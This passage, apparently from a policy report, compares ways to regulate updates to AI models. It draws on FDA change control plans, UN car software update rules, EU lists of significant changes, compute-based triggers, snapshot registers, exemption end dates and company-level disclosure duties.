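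FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. It recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or adding support for another brand of scanner may qualify, but the device must keep its intended use. A maker that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

One approved plan covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under that plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, using data from patients who were not in the training set. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for each subgroup of patients. The overall targets prevent gradual decline because they stay fixed.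 The subgroup test is weaker because it compares each version only with the one before it, so a series of small losses could each pass.

Few makers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among devices authorised in 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 in 2025. Those two years alone total 58, more than the 43 found for the whole period, so the studies must have counted differently, but plans are rare by any of these counts. Inexperience does not seem to be the reason. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers found the process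 generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified.

The main objection is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them, and that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The objection is even stronger for general-purpose models, whose providers may not know what a round of reinforcement learning will teach a model until they test it. Neither the EU nor California authorises such models before release, so there is no approval to attach a plan to. Plans suit narrower products better, such as hiring tools. The AI Act's exception for planned changes already works similarly, but, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points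 out, the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give.

### Audited update processes for cars

Carmakers send new software to vehicles that authorities have already approved. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the authorities also check how the carmaker manages updates. The carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system, which covers how it prepares, tests, records and delivers updates.

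Before each update, the carmaker checks whether the update would change the documents behind the car's approval, whether the old test results still cover the updated car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It records the purpose of the update, the systems affected and the outcome of its tests. For updates sent over the air, it also tells the driver what will change and whether the installation succeeded.

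The rule links software to approvals through an identification number called RXSWIN. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems* gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation No. 79. The number begins with "RX79", and the rest identifies the version of the steering software. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for.

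An AI provider could use a similar number to identify the combination of weights, system prompt and safeguards that it tested. If the service returned that number with each answer, a customer could look up the matching evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that makes this possible today.

Carmakers have to trace software across many vehicle variants for years, which is expensive. An AI provider has fewer variants to track but changes them more often, and a small firm would find it hard to pay for a certified process. Bad updates can also get through a good process. Anthropic tested its length limit for Claude Code for several weeks before release and still missed the drop in quality. Car regulators can at least use physical tests of brakes and steering, whereas AI regulators have few agreed thresholds for passing a test.

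### Lists of significant changes

When the EU replaced its medical-device directives with a stricter regulation, it let makers keep selling devices certified under the old rules. Under Article 120 of the Medical Device Regulation, a device loses this protection if the maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems works much the same way, but makers of medical devices have detailed official guidance on what "significant" means.

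OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* describes the flowcharts that the guidance of the same name uses to decide whether a change is significant, including one for software. Significant changes include adding a diagnostic feature or having software replace an input the user used to provide. Ordinary security updates and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk are not significant. After a significant change, the device needs full certification before the maker can sell it again.

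The AI Office could publish a similar list for AI systems. Returning to a version the provider had already assessed, or editing a prompt in a way that affects only tone, could be a permitted repair. Removing a human check or a filter against dangerous requests could count as significant. With this list, a small firm could classify many updates without hiring a lawyer.

Retraining is hard to place on a list because one training run can both correct an error and add an ability. Even the flowcharts for medical devices leave room for disagreement. The consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX advises makers to consult their notified body, the independent organisation that certifies devices, because its opinion may differ. A list therefore works best for clear cases, with tests to decide the rest.

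### Cumulative triggers from a fixed baseline

A cumulative trigger adds up every change since the last full assessment, so a provider gains nothing by dividing a large update into small ones. California and South Korea already count training compute cumulatively, but only up to an absolute level. A model that has passed 10^26 operations can double its compute without reaching another threshold. A relative trigger could reuse the one-third figure that the European Commission considered for original providers and then dropped:

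**compute added since the last full assessment > ⅓ × compute behind the assessed version**

Suppose a provider fully assesses a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds 10 percent of that compute (6 × 10^24 FLOP) in each update. Three updates add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold of 2 × 10^25, and the fourth brings the added total to 2.4 × 10^25. The provider would then have to repeat the full assessment, and the count would start again from the new version.

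CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute is an appealing trigger because it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold spares small developers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that it will stay easy to measure. A law has to specify whether to count failed training runs, the generation of synthetic data, and the learning a model does after release. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and maths even though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs when pre-training was the main source of progress, but that this becomes harder as providers rely more on other methods.

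A second trigger based on test results would catch improvements that use little compute. The provider would run the same tests on every version and repeat the full assessment if any dangerous ability rose more than a set margin above the baseline. FDA uses a fixed baseline for a related purpose. Many manufacturers bring a medical device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, a rival must compare its product with the version FDA authorised before any planned changes were made, unless FDA has since cleared a later version.

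Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a serious objection to triggers of this kind. If finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. The objection is weaker if the law requires the tests, because skipping them would then be a breach. Developers could still tune their models to score low, so the regulator would need some tests that developers had not seen.

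### A register of snapshots

Outsiders often can't tell which version of a model a provider was serving on a given day. With a register, the provider would file an entry before serving each new snapshot. The entry would contain the main parts of a change record, including the pre-training run and a hash of the weights. The provider would also give notice, perhaps 14 days, before pointing an alias to a different snapshot. Auditors could then check claims of legacy status against records made at the time.

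Parts of this system already exist. China makes some providers keep their algorithm registrations current, Google gives notice before it points a "latest" name to a different model version, and Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash. Under the UN's vehicle rule, a carmaker that doesn't store software identification numbers (RXSWINs) in its cars must declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change.

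Filing an entry would take little work if the provider already kept a change record, but frequent filings can become a burden. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a 2026 document that proposes dropping the requirement to declare every new version of vehicle software, because carmakers now declare versions separately for each regulation.

A hash shows that two files are identical, but it doesn't show what a model can do. The provider could also register one set of weights and serve another, so auditors would still need inspections, statistical tests or protected hardware. The provider could protect commercial secrets by publishing the hash of a system prompt and giving the full text only to the regulator. The notice period would need an exception for urgent repairs, so that a provider could return at once to an earlier registered snapshot and report the change afterwards.

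### A fixed end date for every exemption

A known end date limits the damage a badly drafted exemption can do. The AI Act sets one, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If lawmakers extended this deadline to private firms, an employer could no longer use an exempt hiring tool indefinitely. The regulator could enforce the deadline without deciding which updates were significant.

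Firms whose old products are still in use would have to pay for an assessment or withdraw the product, and a small firm with one product might not survive either option. The rule would also do nothing about large updates until the date arrived.

Experience with medical devices suggests that lawmakers may not keep to the date. Devices with old certificates were due to meet the new regulation by May 2024, but as the deadline approached, the EU moved it to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Freyer and colleagues conclude that such extensions have not solved the underlying problems. Makers have cancelled launches and withdrawn products, especially devices for rare diseases, and the notified bodies still have limited capacity. Repeated extensions also reward firms that waited over those that prepared in time. An end date is therefore credible only if enough assessors are available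 to handle the applications that arrive just before it.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead of the model, which would avoid most of these classification problems. Their example threshold covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

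Their argument starts with the question "what counts as a new model?" Developers create models by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to existing ones. Requiring a major disclosure after every minor edit would be unworkable, but any looser definition could miss the changes that matter. They propose instead that a covered company disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The duty would be the same whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

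They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its failure to manage its risks can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays the same once it leaves the factory. Company-based rules can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

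Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several legal entities to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less than $1 billion. They accept this and admit they have no "very good answer" for regulating those firms, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

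A company would still have to decide whether a gain in capability is "substantial", much as a developer in California decides whether a model is "substantially modified". But a mistake would matter less, because the next regular report would be due anyway. Misjudging an update could delay a disclosure, whereas in California it could let the developer avoid the report altogether.

The proposal would not replace the EU's other rules. Copyright holders would still need to know which data went into which model, and most providers of hiring tools would be far too small for the proposal to cover.

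### Proposals and drafts in 2026

In the EU, the most developed proposal is to add change plans to the Medical Device Regulation. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025, and lawmakers were still negotiating it in late August 2026. The EU's July amendment to the AI Act set a fixed end date for the extra time to mark AI output but kept the open-ended exemption for private firms' high-risk systems. Vehicle regulators are also extending their approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification numbers to 13 vehicle regulations.

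OpenAI's June proposal would write the main state frontier laws into US federal law and keep their triggers, some of which are based on the model and others on the company's revenue. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal centre define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, in a definition that regulators could update as the technology changes.

According to Lawfare, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and a government agency would supervise it. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers in this way, as an example of rules that keep pace with an industry. Such a body could revise a list of significant changes much faster than Congress, but critics fear that the industry would control it.

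Anthropic's regular Risk Reports already resemble the reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, because the reports cover all of the company's public models, regardless of how it numbers them. There has been less progress on a register of hashed snapshots, which neither the EU's 2026 amendment nor the California and New York laws require.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that a regulator has the staff to enforce each rule.

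| Rule | Catches large changes | Allows quick fixes | Ease of checking | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved change plan | Yes, if they fall outside the plan | Only fixes the plan covers | Good, because the limits are written down | High at first, lower for later updates |
| Audited update process | Usually, but the provider makes the first judgement | Yes | Good for records, poor for judgements | High |
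| List of significant changes | Only the kinds listed | Yes, for listed repairs | Good for clear cases | Low |
| Cumulative trigger | Yes, even when divided into small steps | Yes, below the trigger | Good with access to training records and old versions | Moderate, mainly for repeated tests |
| Snapshot register | Records them but requires no tests | Yes, if urgent repairs need no advance notice | Good for inspectors, limited for outsiders | Low |
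| Fixed end date | Not before the date | Yes | Very good | High at the deadline |
| Duties on the company | Yes, at the firms covered | Yes | Moderate, because inspectors must understand the whole company | None below the threshold |

Lawmakers can combine these rules. For the largest developers, regular company reports would fit well with a cumulative trigger, because the reports would cover every model and the trigger would determine when a model needed a full assessment. A register would give inspectors the history they need to check both.

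A cheaper rule for exempt hiring tools would list the permitted repairs and set a fixed date for the exemption to end. A provider whose tool ranked older applicants too low could retrain it without losing the exemption if tests against the original version showed that the retraining had introduced no new risk. The provider would still have to bring the tool into full compliance by the end date.
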